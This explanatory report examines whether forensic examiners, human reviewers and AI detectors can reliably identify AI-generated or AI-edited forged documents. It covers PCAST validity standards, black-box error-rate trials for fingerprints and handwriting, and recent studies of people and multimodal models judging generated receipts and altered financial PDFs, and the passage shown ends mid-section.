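# Can forensic examination reliably detect AI-generated forged documents?

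## What is an AI-forged document, and what does examining one involve?

A forged document misstates who issued it or what the issuer said. A payslip that the named company never issued is a forgery, and so is a real bank statement on which somebody has replaced the account holder's name. Until recently, a good forgery took skill, patience with editing software or a paid template. Generative AI, which produces text and images on request, has made most of that unnecessary. Anyone with a chatbot can now ask for a receipt, a sick note or a letter and have it within a minute.

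Forensic document examiners investigate where documents came from and whether they have been altered, often for courts. They see few of the documents that banks, insurers and employers act on. Loan officers, claims handlers and software do most of the checking, usually from a picture or a file.

### Four kinds of AI forgery

An AI model can generate an entire document from a typed request, such as what looks like a photograph of a creased receipt, shadows included, from a restaurant that may not exist. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* shows early examples from OpenAI's GPT-4o, including a bar bill and a sick note for the site's own editorial bot. For *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) produced 935 such receipts to test detection. Their corresponding author works for Scam.ai, a company that sells detectors. Because these receipts are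 not altered versions of genuine ones, an examiner who searches them for signs of alteration will find none.

An AI-edited document, by contrast, starts from a real one. For example, someone might have an image model repaint the total on a genuine supplier invoice in matching type. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this to 4,061 real receipts and forms in *AIForge-Doc*, a study with one author at Scam.ai. On one Indonesian receipt, they changed an amount from 27,500.00 to 15,710.64. The edits cost about one cent each and covered a median of 0.9% of the image, leaving the surrounding paper, logo and lighting authentic.

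Some edits change a document's text without altering any image. A native PDF, the kind that comes straight from a bank, stores its words as text with fonts and positions, and the viewer draws the page each time somebody opens it. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave 47 genuine financial documents from one consenting holder to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in several steps with software tools. The agents replaced the holder's name, address and account identifiers with those of three fictitious loan applicants and left every amount, date and balance unchanged. This produced 134 forged PDFs in the issuers' own fonts and layouts. The researchers are Scam.ai employees and made the files for research. Their method doesn't repaint any pixels, so an examiner can't look for repainted areas as evidence of forgery.

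The last kind is a letter or email that AI writes in another person's name. PYMNTS's *68% of Finance Leaders Say AI Gives Fraudsters the Upper Hand* (2026) describes the typical business case, a convincing email asking to change the bank details for a payment. The file may be ordinary, with only the author's name false, so an examiner has to rely on the writing and the record of how the message travelled.

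### "Did AI make this?" and "Is this forged?"

Whether AI produced a document and whether the document is forged are different questions, and treating an answer to one as an answer to the other causes much confusion. A landlord who has a chatbot draft a tenant's reference, reads it and signs it in her own name has issued a genuine document, as has an insurer that generates all its letters with a language model.

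Many forgeries involve no AI. *Fake Invoices and Receipts in Accounting*, by Thornton et al., describes older methods, in which employees drew up receipts by hand or in simple image editors, or changed the amount or date on real documents. Researchers have mostly studied forgeries of this older type. Of the public collections that Zhang and colleagues compared, the two largest hold 304,000 and 170,000 altered images, none altered with AI.

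Thornton and colleagues also mention invoices from shell companies. If a real shell company sends an invoice for work that nobody did, the invoice is fraudulent but not forged in the sense used here, because the issuer is who it appears to be. Examining the document could not expose this kind of fraud.

A recreated copy of a lost receipt is a harder case. It is still a forgery, because the shop did not issue it, but the purchase was real, and an employer may reasonably want to treat that employee differently. In a survey for Emburse, a firm that sells expense software, 40% of US employees admitted to having made a fake expense receipt with AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026). That total includes 19% who invented a purchase, 15% who inflated a real one, and 6% who recreated a lost receipt.

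Metadata can sometimes show directly that an image was made by AI. OpenAI, for example, labels GPT-4o's images this way, though The Decoder notes that users may find ways to remove the label. Even when the label survives, it shows only how the image was made. Software that recognises AI images won't help an employer detect a receipt that someone altered in Photoshop.

### Who examines documents, and what reaches them

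The *Standard for Minimum Training Requirements for Forensic Document Examiners* (2026), a US standard from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' Standards Board, requires a bachelor's degree with some science, adequate eyesight and colour perception, and a supervised apprenticeship estimated at 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work.

Loan and claims staff work under different conditions. Ren and colleagues hired three people with experience as underwriters or loan processors and gave each a package of 42 to 47 files. They advertised the job as one to three hours for $25 or $30, which is roughly one to four minutes a file. This was a research task, so it is only a rough guide to conditions at a lender. Small expense claims may have no reviewer at all. AppZen, which sells expense-auditing software, believes employees deliberately keep fake receipts below their companies' limits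 for automatic approval.

A detector is software that scores how likely a document is to be forged or AI-made. Some detectors look for traces that editing or image generation leaves in the pixels. Institutions can also ask a multimodal model, a general AI model that reads images as well as text, to judge the document.

Much of the evidence examiners traditionally use is in the physical document. Forensic Science Simplified's *Principles of Forensic Document Examination*, a guide for lay readers, lists ink, paper, writing tools, stamps and seals among the things that can connect a document to a source, along with erasures and substituted pages. A pen also dents the sheets beneath the one it writes on. An electrostatic device can make these dents visible because they carry less negative charge than the paper around them, so toner collects there. Examiners have recovered writing from up to seven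 layers below the original, according to Forensic Science Simplified's *How It's Done*.

A photograph records only the colour and shape of a physical document. *The Forensic Examination of Non-Original Documents and Images* (LaPorte, 2013) observed that examiners often discount copies, poor images and PDFs when asked how the original was made, and tested whether they could still identify ink type and printing process from such material. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of identity-document forgery, compares the ways a document can reach a checker. Direct inspection lets the checker see inks that react to ultraviolet light and feel raised features. A good flatbed scan loses those but preserves microprinting. A phone photograph adds blur, distortion and compression, but it also carries noise from the camera's sensor and may show the ripple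 pattern that appears when someone photographs a screen. If the document has an electronic chip and the checker has a reader, the chip allows a cryptographic check that no picture can imitate.

Native PDFs have no ink to examine, so their evidence is in the file. When Ren and colleagues altered PDFs, the original holder's name survived in the bookmarks of some pay stubs. A screenshot of the same page would discard the bookmarks. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), from Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology and Baidu, found that documents arrive as camera photographs, screenshots and born-digital files. They used only the photographs in their first experiment so that differences between these types would not distort the comparison.

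AppZen reports that some employees add fake scanning watermarks to generated invoices to make them look scanned. A wholly generated receipt never existed on paper, so asking for the original is a test, though a weak one, because many honest people throw receipts away.

### How to count a detector's mistakes

Critics of forensic science want error counts from suitable trials before they accept that a method has foundational validity, meaning evidence that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with known error rates. Suppose a trial gives a detector 100 forged and 100 genuine documents. The detector scores each one and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. The table gives invented results for one detector at two thresholds.

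| Threshold | Forged, alarm | Forged, no alarm | Genuine, alarm | Genuine, no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 40 | 2 | 98 |
| Low | 90 | 10 | 20 | 80 |

The detection rate is the share of forged documents that the detector flags, here 60% at the high threshold and 90% at the low one. The false positive rate is the share of genuine documents that it wrongly flags, here 2% and 20% respectively. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, because a vendor could make a poor one look excellent by quoting only the better figure. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested five multimodal models on their generated receipts and 300 real ones. xAI's Grok 4 caught nearly every generated receipt but also flagged 90.3% of the real ones. Meta's LLaMA 4 Scout rarely flagged real receipts but missed 89% of the generated ones.

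To measure a detector's performance without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random forged item above a random genuine one. With 100 of each there are 10,000 pairs, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the forged document has the higher score, with ties counting half. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. An AUC calculated from only the two thresholds in the table would be 0.90. On the altered receipts and forms of Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o reached 0.509, about the same as guessing.

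A detector can have a good AUC but a poor detection rate at the threshold an institution would choose. Fu and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of real images. DDA, one of the stronger detectors they tested, had an AUC of 0.87 on photographs of documents but caught 59% of the AI-made ones at that threshold.

The base rate is the share of forged documents among all those received. The table uses a base rate of one half because that was convenient for the trial. The rate for an insurer or employer is likely to be far lower, and when it is very low, most of the documents that even a good detector flags can be genuine.

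### How common AI forgery is

Good counts hardly exist. Most published figures come from firms that sell detection, and these firms can count only what they flagged.

The most widely repeated figure in 2026 comes from AppZen, which found no AI-made receipts among the fake ones it caught in March 2025. By mid-May 2026, 70.8% of them came from AI tools, according to Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*. People had previously relied mostly on templates from websites, Gaetano (2026) reported in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars*. The figure is a share of flagged fakes, as Corbeels (2026) says in *AI-Generated Receipts Reshape Expense Fraud Controls*. A PYMNTS headline overstated it as 71% of expense fraud, a good deal of which uses genuine receipts for personal purchases.

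The underlying numbers are modest, with 1,471 receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies totalling $148,143, or about $100 each. AppZen's co-founder called fake receipts "an extremely small percentage" of all those employees submit. A rising share may also mean that software has become better at recognising AI images, and the published figures do not separate that from a change in what people submit.

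AppZen's figures are also hard to reconcile with the Emburse survey. If two in five US employees had faked a receipt with AI, there should have been many more than 745 culprits at 174 companies, at least one of which is among the ten largest in the US. Either the survey figure is too high, or AppZen's software misses most of the fakes, or both. One of the few figures from outside the industry comes from a criminal case that Das and colleagues cite. The operator of OnlyFake, a site that charged about $15 for a fake passport or driving licence, pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 AI-generated documents.

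Not all accountants share the alarm. In *Expenses fraud* (2025), an article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), the institute's head of data analytics, Ian Pay, called AI receipts "still fairly easy to spot" for anyone who knows what to look for, such as overly uniform wear or a missing VAT number. He had "yet to see" one that would fool him. He said this on 13 November 2025, when AppZen's latest figure for AI's share of fakes was about 14%. By August 2026, Richard Atkinson, head of fraud and identity for Australia and New Zealand at the credit-data company Experian, thought manual review of AI-made payslips and bank statements was "nearing on impossible". In Tchetchenian's interview, *Experian's fraud chief says AI documents 'near impossible' to detect* (2026), he attributed much of the improvement in forgeries to an image model released the same month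 Pay spoke.

Experian sells fraud checks, and Pay's remark is now a year old. A more basic weakness in Pay's confidence is that a reviewer who has never noticed a convincing fake may still have approved several.

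## What must be shown before a forensic method counts as valid?

American courts had trouble with experts who vouched for their own methods long before image generators existed, and DNA analysis exposed the problem. Laboratories could reopen old cases and check whether a hair that an examiner had matched to the defendant really came from that person. In 9 of 80 cases in which FBI examiners had found two hairs indistinguishable under the microscope, DNA showed that they came from different people. By 2016 DNA tests had exonerated 342 people in the United States. Roughly half of those convictions had rested partly on forensic testimony that was untested or oversold, according to *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Bill Richards spent nearly 23 years in prison for his wife's murder, in a case where a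 forensic dentist testified that a mark on her hand clearly matched him, according to The Intercept's *FBI and DOJ Vow to Continue Using Junk Science* (2016). The California Supreme Court overturned the conviction in May 2016.

Congress had already ordered a review of the whole field, which became the National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009). The report attributed the failures to the system rather than to a few rogue analysts. Many disciplines that compare marks or patterns lacked a proper way to determine error rates and any studies of how common the supposedly distinctive features were.

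The National Research Council committee judged document examination less harshly. It concluded that the "scientific basis for handwriting comparisons needs to be strengthened," as quoted in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022). Only limited research had measured how reliably trained examiners worked, but the committee still saw some value in handwriting analysis. It presumed that the analysis of ink and paper had a stronger scientific basis, because the chemistry is well understood, though it had taken no evidence on those methods.

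### PCAST's test

In 2015 President Obama asked PCAST what more science could do for forensic evidence. Its answer covered only methods in which an examiner compares features to decide whether two items share a source, such as a fingerprint from a crime scene and a suspect's finger. It listed handwriting as an example but did not evaluate it. Some document work involves no such comparison. A claims handler who wonders whether a total has been repainted, for example, often has no second item to compare. The core demand still applies, because a trial can measure how often people are right when they say a document has been altered.

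By PCAST's definition, a method has foundational validity when studies have measured its repeatability, reproducibility and accuracy and found them good enough for the intended use. A method is repeatable if an examiner who sees the same samples again reaches the same result, and reproducible if different examiners reach the same result on the same samples. It must be accurate both when the samples share a source and when they do not.

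How researchers test a method depends on how much judgement it needs. PCAST called a method objective if its steps are defined in enough detail for a machine, or a person using hardly any judgement, to carry them out. Researchers can then test each step separately, as they have with DNA from a single person. A method is subjective if the examiner decides which features matter and how much similarity is enough. Nobody can inspect those steps, so researchers have to treat the examiner as a black box, giving many examiners many items of known origin and counting the wrong answers.

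PCAST said that such a trial must use samples as poor as those in real cases, because a trial on clear fingerprints doesn't show how well a method works on smudged ones. Neither the examiners nor the people they deal with during the trial may know the answers. The researchers must fix their analysis in advance, publish their data and have no stake in the result, and a separate group must reach similar conclusions. In some older firearms studies, the right gun was always among the candidates, so examiners could work by elimination. As a result, those studies understated false positives and inconclusive answers more than 100-fold.

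Even a well-designed trial only estimates the error rate. PCAST therefore wanted juries to hear the upper 95% confidence bound, a value the true rate is unlikely to exceed. An examiner who makes no mistakes in 100 tests has an observed error rate of zero, but the true rate could reasonably be as high as 3%.

Validity as applied concerns the case at hand. The examiner must have shown in tests that she can use the method, must have used it properly, and must make her notes available to other scientists. She should report the error rates from the trials and show that the trial samples resemble the evidence. For fingerprints and firearms, PCAST also wanted examiners to disclose whether they knew other facts about the case, because irrelevant information can sway their judgement, an effect called contextual bias. Routine proficiency tests were weak evidence of skill, partly because laboratories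 did not want hard ones. "Easy tests are favored by the community," the president of the leading US testing firm said in 2015. Some laboratories, such as the Houston Forensic Science Center, had begun to put test items into ordinary casework so that examiners did not know they were being tested.

### What the fingerprint trials found

Fingerprint analysis passed. Only two studies met PCAST's design standard, however, and their results were far apart.

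In the FBI's study, published in 2011, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of fingerprints. To make the pairs from different fingers hard, the researchers searched a database of 58 million people's prints for close lookalikes. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 3,628 conclusive judgements on these pairs, or about 1 in 600, with an upper bound of 1 in 306. About seven months later, 75 of the examiners judged some of the pairs again and made no false matches in 476 conclusive judgements on pairs from different fingers.

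The Miami-Dade police fingerprint study of 2014 found 42 false matches in 995 conclusive judgements, or 1 in 24, with an upper bound of 1 in 18. Its pairs of prints from different fingers should have been easier to tell apart, because nobody had searched a large database for similar prints.

Prosecutors objected to the 1 in 18 figure. Amie Ely, of the state attorneys general's association, pointed out that the study was unpublished and that its researchers attributed most of the errors to clerical mistakes, which a second examiner had caught. Her account was only partly right. The researchers thought 35 of the 42 errors looked clerical but were not certain, and a second examiner rechecked only 15 of the 42, excluding 13 and calling 2 inconclusive. PCAST refused to drop the 35 because researchers who can discard errors after seeing them can produce almost any error rate. Without those 35,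 the upper bound falls to 1 in 73, still about four times the FBI's.

The gap shows how much an error rate depends on who was tested and how. A bank that learns a detector's error rate from a single study is in a similar position to a jury that hears only the FBI's figure.

### Why experience and accreditation do not count

A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the bureau's error rate was one in 11 million, because it knew of one mistake among the roughly 11 million identifications it had made in 11 years. As PCAST pointed out, this calculation assumes that every mistake was discovered. Examiners seldom find out the right answer in casework, so casework cannot show them how often they are wrong.

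An examiner's confidence does not show that a method is valid either. In 2004 an FBI examiner wrongly declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the Madrid train bombing belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a man in Oregon. Firearms examiners had built confidence into their definition of a match. They could declare one when two marks agreed so closely that it was a "practical impossibility" for a different tool to have made them. When PCAST asked what that meant, the FBI Laboratory replied that it was the certitude that exists when there is sufficient agreement, which is circular.

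PCAST also did not accept training, certification or accreditation as evidence that a method is valid, because disciplines with no scientific basis can have them too. By this standard, the 4,000-hour apprenticeship for document examiners is a good reason to expect skill, but it does not measure it. PCAST did accept that experience can qualify an expert for other kinds of judgement, such as a surgeon's opinion on whether a colleague acted properly during an operation.

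### The replies, and PCAST's answer

Law enforcement was hostile to the report. In its *Comments on* the report, dated the day of the report's release, the FBI agreed that forensic science needed high standards and more research money. But it objected that the council had invented its own criteria, applied them inconsistently and never said how many studies were enough. It also said that the council had overlooked numerous published studies that seemed to meet the criteria. Attorney General Loretta Lynch announced that the Justice Department "will not be adopting the recommendations", according to press coverage quoted by Ely.

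Others attacked the council itself. NDAA (2016), the prosecutors' association, said the council demanded independent studies but was not independent itself. Ely noted that the council's co-chair, the geneticist Eric Lander, sat on the board of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and had testified for the defence in an early DNA case. The scientific advisory board of the DC Department of Forensic Sciences cited reviews that found that the council had misapplied statistics and that its whole approach was flawed.

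In an addendum, PCAST (2017) checked the complaint about missing studies. It asked the critics for studies, received replies from 26 parties and considered the more than 400 papers they cited, most of which it had already seen. In late December 2016 the Justice Department told the council that it had no additional studies. Many respondents argued that validity could be established without a suitable trial, but none named another way to establish it.

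Disclosing Lander's connections is fair, but they do not affect the argument. The fingerprint counts came from the FBI and a police department. The council's central claim, that nobody knows an error rate until someone measures it, does not depend on who makes it.

The FBI had a stronger argument about the number of studies. PCAST asked for "multiple" studies in its report and settled on at least two in the addendum. On that basis it failed firearms analysis, which had one well-designed trial, and passed fingerprints, which had two with widely different results. The minimum of two is a convention, though a defensible one. A later firearms study, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, reports 8,640 comparisons by 173 examiners, with false positive rates of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases.

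### Is the black-box requirement too narrow?

The most thoughtful objection came from fingerprint specialists on the US body that develops forensic standards. They accepted black-box studies but feared that emphasising them would use up scarce money needed for research into how examiners reach their conclusions and how to replace judgement with measurement. PCAST largely agreed for methods that had already passed such studies. For other methods, it said a discipline could either run the studies or replace the subjective method with an objective one.

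The specialists also compared themselves with doctors, who often treat patients on experience alone. PCAST answered that a doctor acts with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, whereas the law requires courtroom experts to use reliable methods. An insurer is somewhere in between, because it isn't a court but the customer whose claim it rejects hasn't agreed to be judged on experience alone. Police may investigate on weaker evidence than a prosecutor may put to a jury, and an untested suspicion is likewise less harmful if it only prompts a phone call to the document's issuer.

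Some evidence hardly needs a black-box study because jurors can judge it for themselves. PCAST's example was a torn ransom note, with one half found at the crime scene and the other in the suspect's home. The account holder's real name, left in the bookmarks of an altered pay stub, is similar because an examiner can point to it and anyone can read it. Researchers still need to measure how often innocent files contain such oddities, for instance because a payroll firm reuses an old template. But a reviewer who says that a receipt "looks generated" is asking others to trust a judgement they cannot follow, and only a black-box study can show how often such judgements are right.

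Black-box studies are necessary for judgements of this kind, but they don't explain why errors happen. They give error rates averaged over examiners and samples, and the average may not fit the examiner or the document in a particular case. An institution also needs to know which documents its checkers get wrong.

### The best trial of document examiners

Hicklin and colleagues tested handwriting comparison in the way that fingerprint comparison had already been tested. They assigned 100 comparisons each to 86 practising examiners, half of whom had at least 16 years' experience, over about ten months. Each comparison paired a piece of questioned writing, typically half a page, with one to five samples from a known writer. The writer was the same in 44 comparisons and different in 56, and the examiners did not know these proportions.

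The researchers made the different-writer comparisons hard on purpose. They used lay judges and handwriting software to find people who write alike, and then had document examiners throw out the easy pairs. Ten pairs came from twins. For each comparison the examiners chose one of five answers:

| Answer | Same writer (2,863 trials) | Different writers (3,713 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the known writer | 54.0% | 3.1% |
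| Probably written | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably not written | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Not written | 1.1% | 29.6% |

Overall, the false positive rate was 3.1% and the false negative rate was 1.1%. The false positive rate was 8.7% for twins and 2.5% for everyone else. Examiners gave 23 false "written" answers on one pair of twins, including repeats, and rated 19 of those comparisons easy or very easy.

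Eight of the 86 examiners made 61 of the 114 false positives, and 44 made none. Hicklin and colleagues found that accuracy was linked to training but not to years of experience. Examiners who had less than two years' formal training, had taught themselves, or had testified before finishing their training reached definite conclusions more often, so they were both right and wrong more often. When they concluded "written", they were correct 89.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for better-trained examiners.

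Examiners who were given the same comparison twice repeated their exact answer 68% of the time. Two different examiners gave the same answer only 40% of the time. Most of these differences were about how sure to be, and the examiners directly contradicted each other in only 1.2% of pairings. Second opinions seem useful here, because when one examiner gave a false "written" answer, another examiner gave the same wrong answer only 7.9% of the time.

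This is good evidence that trained people can compare handwriting. It falls short of one thing PCAST asked for, because the FBI paid for the study, as Scientific American reported, and several of the researchers work in its laboratory. More importantly, little of the study bears on forgery. It included no signatures, and as far as the researchers knew, no writer was disguising their hand or imitating another's. The results cover only scans, because too few examiners took part in an optional exercise with physical samples. A typed invoice or a repainted bank statement has no handwriting to compare, so the profession's most relevant trial gives no error rate for the documents that insurers and lenders mostly receive.

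### What to do with "inconclusive"

The 3.1% depends on which trials are counted. Hicklin and colleagues divided the 114 false "written" answers by all 3,713 different-writer trials, including those where the examiner reached no firm view. PCAST held that juries should hear the rate among conclusive answers only, because evidence used against a defendant usually comes from a conclusive examination. In its extreme example, 1,000 tests produce 990 inconclusive results, 10 false matches and no correct answers, so the false positive rate is 1% of all tests but 100% of the conclusive ones.

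Dividing errors by firm answers alone, instead of by all trials, makes little difference for fingerprints, where the FBI's estimate moves only from 1 in 681 to 1 in 604. It changes the handwriting rate much more, because examiners firmly ruled out the known writer in only 29.6% of different-writer trials, or about 1,100. The 114 errors are 9.4% of the firm answers, about 1 in 11 and three times the published rate.

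Both figures are defensible. The 9.4% rate is harsh because it leaves out the correct "probably not written" answers, which make up nearly half of the different-writer answers, and so penalises examiners for caution. The 3.1% rate is flattering because every "no conclusion" answer enlarges the denominator but can never count as an error. One examiner in the trial reached no conclusion in 71% of comparisons, and an examiner who did so every time would be useless despite having an error rate of zero. Counting the wrong "probably written" answers as errors too gives a third rate, 7.9% of all different-writer trials. The full table is more informative than any of these rates, and anyone quoting a single rate should say which it is.

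Examiners may also use a different decision threshold in casework than in a research trial. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* warns that little is known about the thresholds examiners use in casework, and that lowering them when the other evidence looks strong puts innocent suspects at greater risk. An examiner who avoids firm conclusions in a research trial but gives them in court will make more errors in court than the trial predicts. Unanswered items raise a related problem, which *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* addresses with statistical models. In the handwriting trial, 22 of the 86 examiners completed fewer than 90 of their 100 comparisons.

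Vendors can make a detector's error rate look better in the same way. If the software does not score blurred photographs, or sends doubtful ones to a human reviewer, its vendor can quote a very low error rate for the rest. A buyer should ask what share of documents the software gave no result for, and what happened to them.

### What carries over to software

PCAST preferred objective methods and hoped that machine-learning image analysis would soon replace human judgement on fingerprints. It still expected software to be tested. For programs that interpret DNA mixed from several people, it wanted evidence that the method was valid, that its limits were known and that the code implemented the method correctly.

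A murder case in New York State showed why trials are needed, when two commercial programs disagreed about whether a sample contained a trace, around 1%, of the defendant's DNA. When PCAST met the developers, one of them, Mark Perlin, argued that trials were unnecessary because his software's mathematics could not wrongly implicate anyone. PCAST was not persuaded, because even sound mathematics depends on assumptions about real samples, and those assumptions can be wrong. The published trials supported such programs only for mixtures of up to three people in which the person of interest had contributed at least a fifth of the DNA.

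Most AI-image detectors, like human examiners, have to be validated as a whole. Although they use no human judgement, they learn from examples instead of following written steps, so a laboratory cannot validate them one step at a time. It has to run the detector on documents of known origin and count its errors.

Repeatability, at least, is usually easy to achieve. The same version of a conventional detector gives the same file the same score every time, and few of the handwriting examiners were that consistent. A multimodal model may give different answers for the same file, because such models commonly choose their words with some randomness. If an email program compresses a photograph, the result is a different file and may get a different score.

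A detector that gives the same result every time also repeats its mistakes, whereas a second handwriting examiner usually avoids the first one's. An insurer that wants an independent second opinion needs a different kind of check.

The larger difference is that the forgeries a detector has to recognise keep changing. The ridges on a finger do not change to suit the person who left the print, so a study from 2011 is still informative about fingerprints today. Image generators change within months, and forgers can choose whichever one evades detection. In the addendum, PCAST wrote that the problems used in a trial set the bounds within which a method is valid. A detection rate measured on receipts from GPT-4o is therefore established only for those receipts, and a new generator requires a new trial. The false positive rate should last longer, because it depends on genuine documents, which change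 more slowly. It still needs measuring again when a lender starts accepting phone photographs in place of scans, or when the detector is updated.

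## How well do people spot AI-forged documents, and what biases them?

Few researchers have measured how well people recognise AI forgeries, and nobody has done it as rigorously as Hicklin and colleagues did for handwriting. Of the two most informative studies so far, one tested members of the public on photographs and the other tested three experienced loan reviewers on altered financial records. In both, people missed many forgeries and mistook ordinary features of genuine documents for signs of forgery.

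### Lay people and evidence photographs

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 genuine photographs of the kind people send in to support a complaint or an insurance claim, with 20 in each of ten categories, such as car damage, spoiled food and receipts. GPT-4o described each photograph, and six image generators each made a new picture from that description. The researchers did not select the most convincing results.

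The participants were 136 adults recruited online, with no forensic training. Each saw 10 genuine and 10 AI-made pictures. They knew that some pictures might be AI-made, and they could take their time but could not zoom in. Excluding the 5.4% of answers that were "unsure", they were right 64.8% of the time, missing 34.6% of the AI-made pictures and wrongly flagging 35.8% of the genuine ones.

Success depended heavily on the generator. The table also gives the average for four multimodal models that judged the same pictures.

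| Source of the picture | Flagged by people | Flagged by models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |
| Genuine photographs | 35.8% | 0% |

Participants did slightly better than chance at spotting pictures made by Flux-2-Max and Gemini-3-Pro-Image, although Tan and colleagues describe the results as no better than a coin toss. Someone who cannot tell the difference flags genuine and AI-made pictures equally often, but these participants flagged the genuine ones less often. On an even mix of genuine photographs and Gemini-3-Pro-Image pictures, they would have been right about 56% of the time, which is too low to justify an insurer rejecting a claim.

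### Why real receipts looked fake

Participants called 51.3% of the real receipts and other written records fake, the highest false positive rate of the ten categories. They also caught 70.9% of the fake ones, the third-highest detection rate, but probably in large part because they were suspicious of receipts in general.

Many participants explained their answers in comments, and those who wrongly rejected a real receipt pointed to creases and blurred patches that did not join up, paper that was not a clean rectangle, and misaligned text. All of these are normal on till receipts, which are printed on thin, heat-sensitive paper that curls and creases easily. The participants were probably looking for the right kind of fault, since early image generators were known for garbled text and shapes that did not quite meet, but they did not realize how untidy a genuine receipt can be.

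Tan and colleagues conclude that telling people to watch for odd text would not help, because they already do. They recommend training people to recognize genuine imperfections. Ian Pay of the ICAEW advises treating overly uniform wear as a warning sign, which is contrary to the participants' instinct. A reviewer who has only heard that "creases can give a fake away" could reject a genuine document or accept a forged one.

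The 51.3% figure is rough because it comes from 119 judgements on only 20 real items, with a margin of error from 42% to 60%. Unfamiliar layouts may also have contributed to the result, since participants wrote 98% of their comments in Chinese, while the researchers gathered the pictures from public datasets and web searches.

Slower answers were less accurate. The fastest fifth, at about 12 seconds each, were right 72.0% of the time, and the slowest fifth, at about two minutes each, were right 60.6% of the time. This is probably because people spend longest on the pictures they cannot make up their minds about. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy, which rose from about 30% when people rated their confidence 2 out of 7 to 82% when they rated it 7.

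A claims handler would probably reject fewer real receipts than the participants in the experiment did, and miss more of the fakes. Half of the pictures in the experiment were AI-made and the participants had been warned, whereas most documents that reach an insurer are genuine. People are more likely to overlook rare things, as the cognitive scientist Itiel Dror notes in *Biased and Biasing* (2025).

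### The models erred the other way

The four multimodal models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B) classified no genuine photographs as fake. Their detection rates ranged from 32% for GPT-5.1 to 58% for Gemini 3 Flash, but the highest rate on pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image was 14%.

By the reasoning PCAST applied to fingerprint examiners, a false positive rate of zero on 200 genuine pictures is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. For receipts, with only 20 genuine items, the true rate could be as high as 14%. Some multimodal models also have higher false positive rates, as Grok 4 did on Zhang and colleagues' real receipts.

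The models' explanations help account for the misses. When GPT-5.1 answered "real", 96% of its explanations were stock phrases about natural lighting or the absence of AI artefacts, with nothing specific to the picture. One AI-made picture showed burnt toast on a plate beside freshly diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way, but all four models accepted it as real with a confidence of 6 or 7 out of 7.

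The models could tell real pictures from fake ones better than their verdicts suggest. When each verdict and its confidence rating are combined into a single score, Gemini 3 Flash has an AUC of 0.81, against 0.69 for the human participants. Its verdicts understated this ability because it had a very high threshold for calling a picture fake. It did best on receipts and written records, where it was right 90% of the time. With no false positives, that means it detected about 88% of the fakes. This category is the closest to this report's subject, and the model clearly outdid people on it. Zhang and colleagues also found that models outdid human annotators on receipts.

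The generators and models behind these results were current around the end of 2025, and Tan and colleagues expected newer ones to change the exact figures within weeks. They think the split between easy and hard generators will last longer.

### Does combining people and models help?

The researchers recorded which judges were right about each picture, then calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' records. A correlation of 1 means two judges were right and wrong on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means their errors were unrelated. The correlation was between 0.66 and 0.84 for pairs of models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models.

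All four models missed the same 38.8% of the AI-made pictures. Four independent judges of the same average skill would all have missed about 10%. An institution therefore gains little by buying several models. Adding people helps more. The human majority was right and the model majority wrong on 18.8% of pictures, and the reverse was true on 10.4%. Both were wrong on 15.2%.

Tan and colleagues call the errors of people and models largely uncorrelated, which is a little too strong. If the errors had been unrelated, the human and model majorities would both have been wrong on about 9% of pictures, but they were both wrong on 15.2%. The human majority was also a handful of people at most, and a single reviewer would be less reliable.

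When a person and a model disagree about a document, the disagreement does not show which is right. In this experiment, a flag from a model was good evidence of a fake, because the models never flagged a genuine picture. When the models flagged nothing, the judgment depended almost entirely on people, who flagged more than a third of genuine pictures. A sensible rule would order a further check if either the person or the model flags a document, but would not reject it on one flag alone.

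### What three loan reviewers noticed

Laypeople looking at a web page are a poor substitute for an underwriter reviewing a loan file. Ren and colleagues, who work for the detector company Scam.ai, came closer to that setting by giving three reviewers the PDFs in which AI agents had replaced the account holder's identity. The reviewers did an ordinary first-pass review without knowing that the files were forged. In 132 judgements, they marked files clear 115 times, suspicious 15 times and as needing more information twice.

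The researchers then compared every stated concern with the genuine original. Only 14 of the 132 judgements, or 10.6%, contained a concern that traced to the edit. All 14 rested on identifiers that did not match:

- In nine, the reviewer saw that an account number differed between two parts of the same statement.
- In three, the applicant's taxpayer number differed from one tax form to another.
- In two, the account in a balance letter did not correspond to the brokerage statement sent with it.

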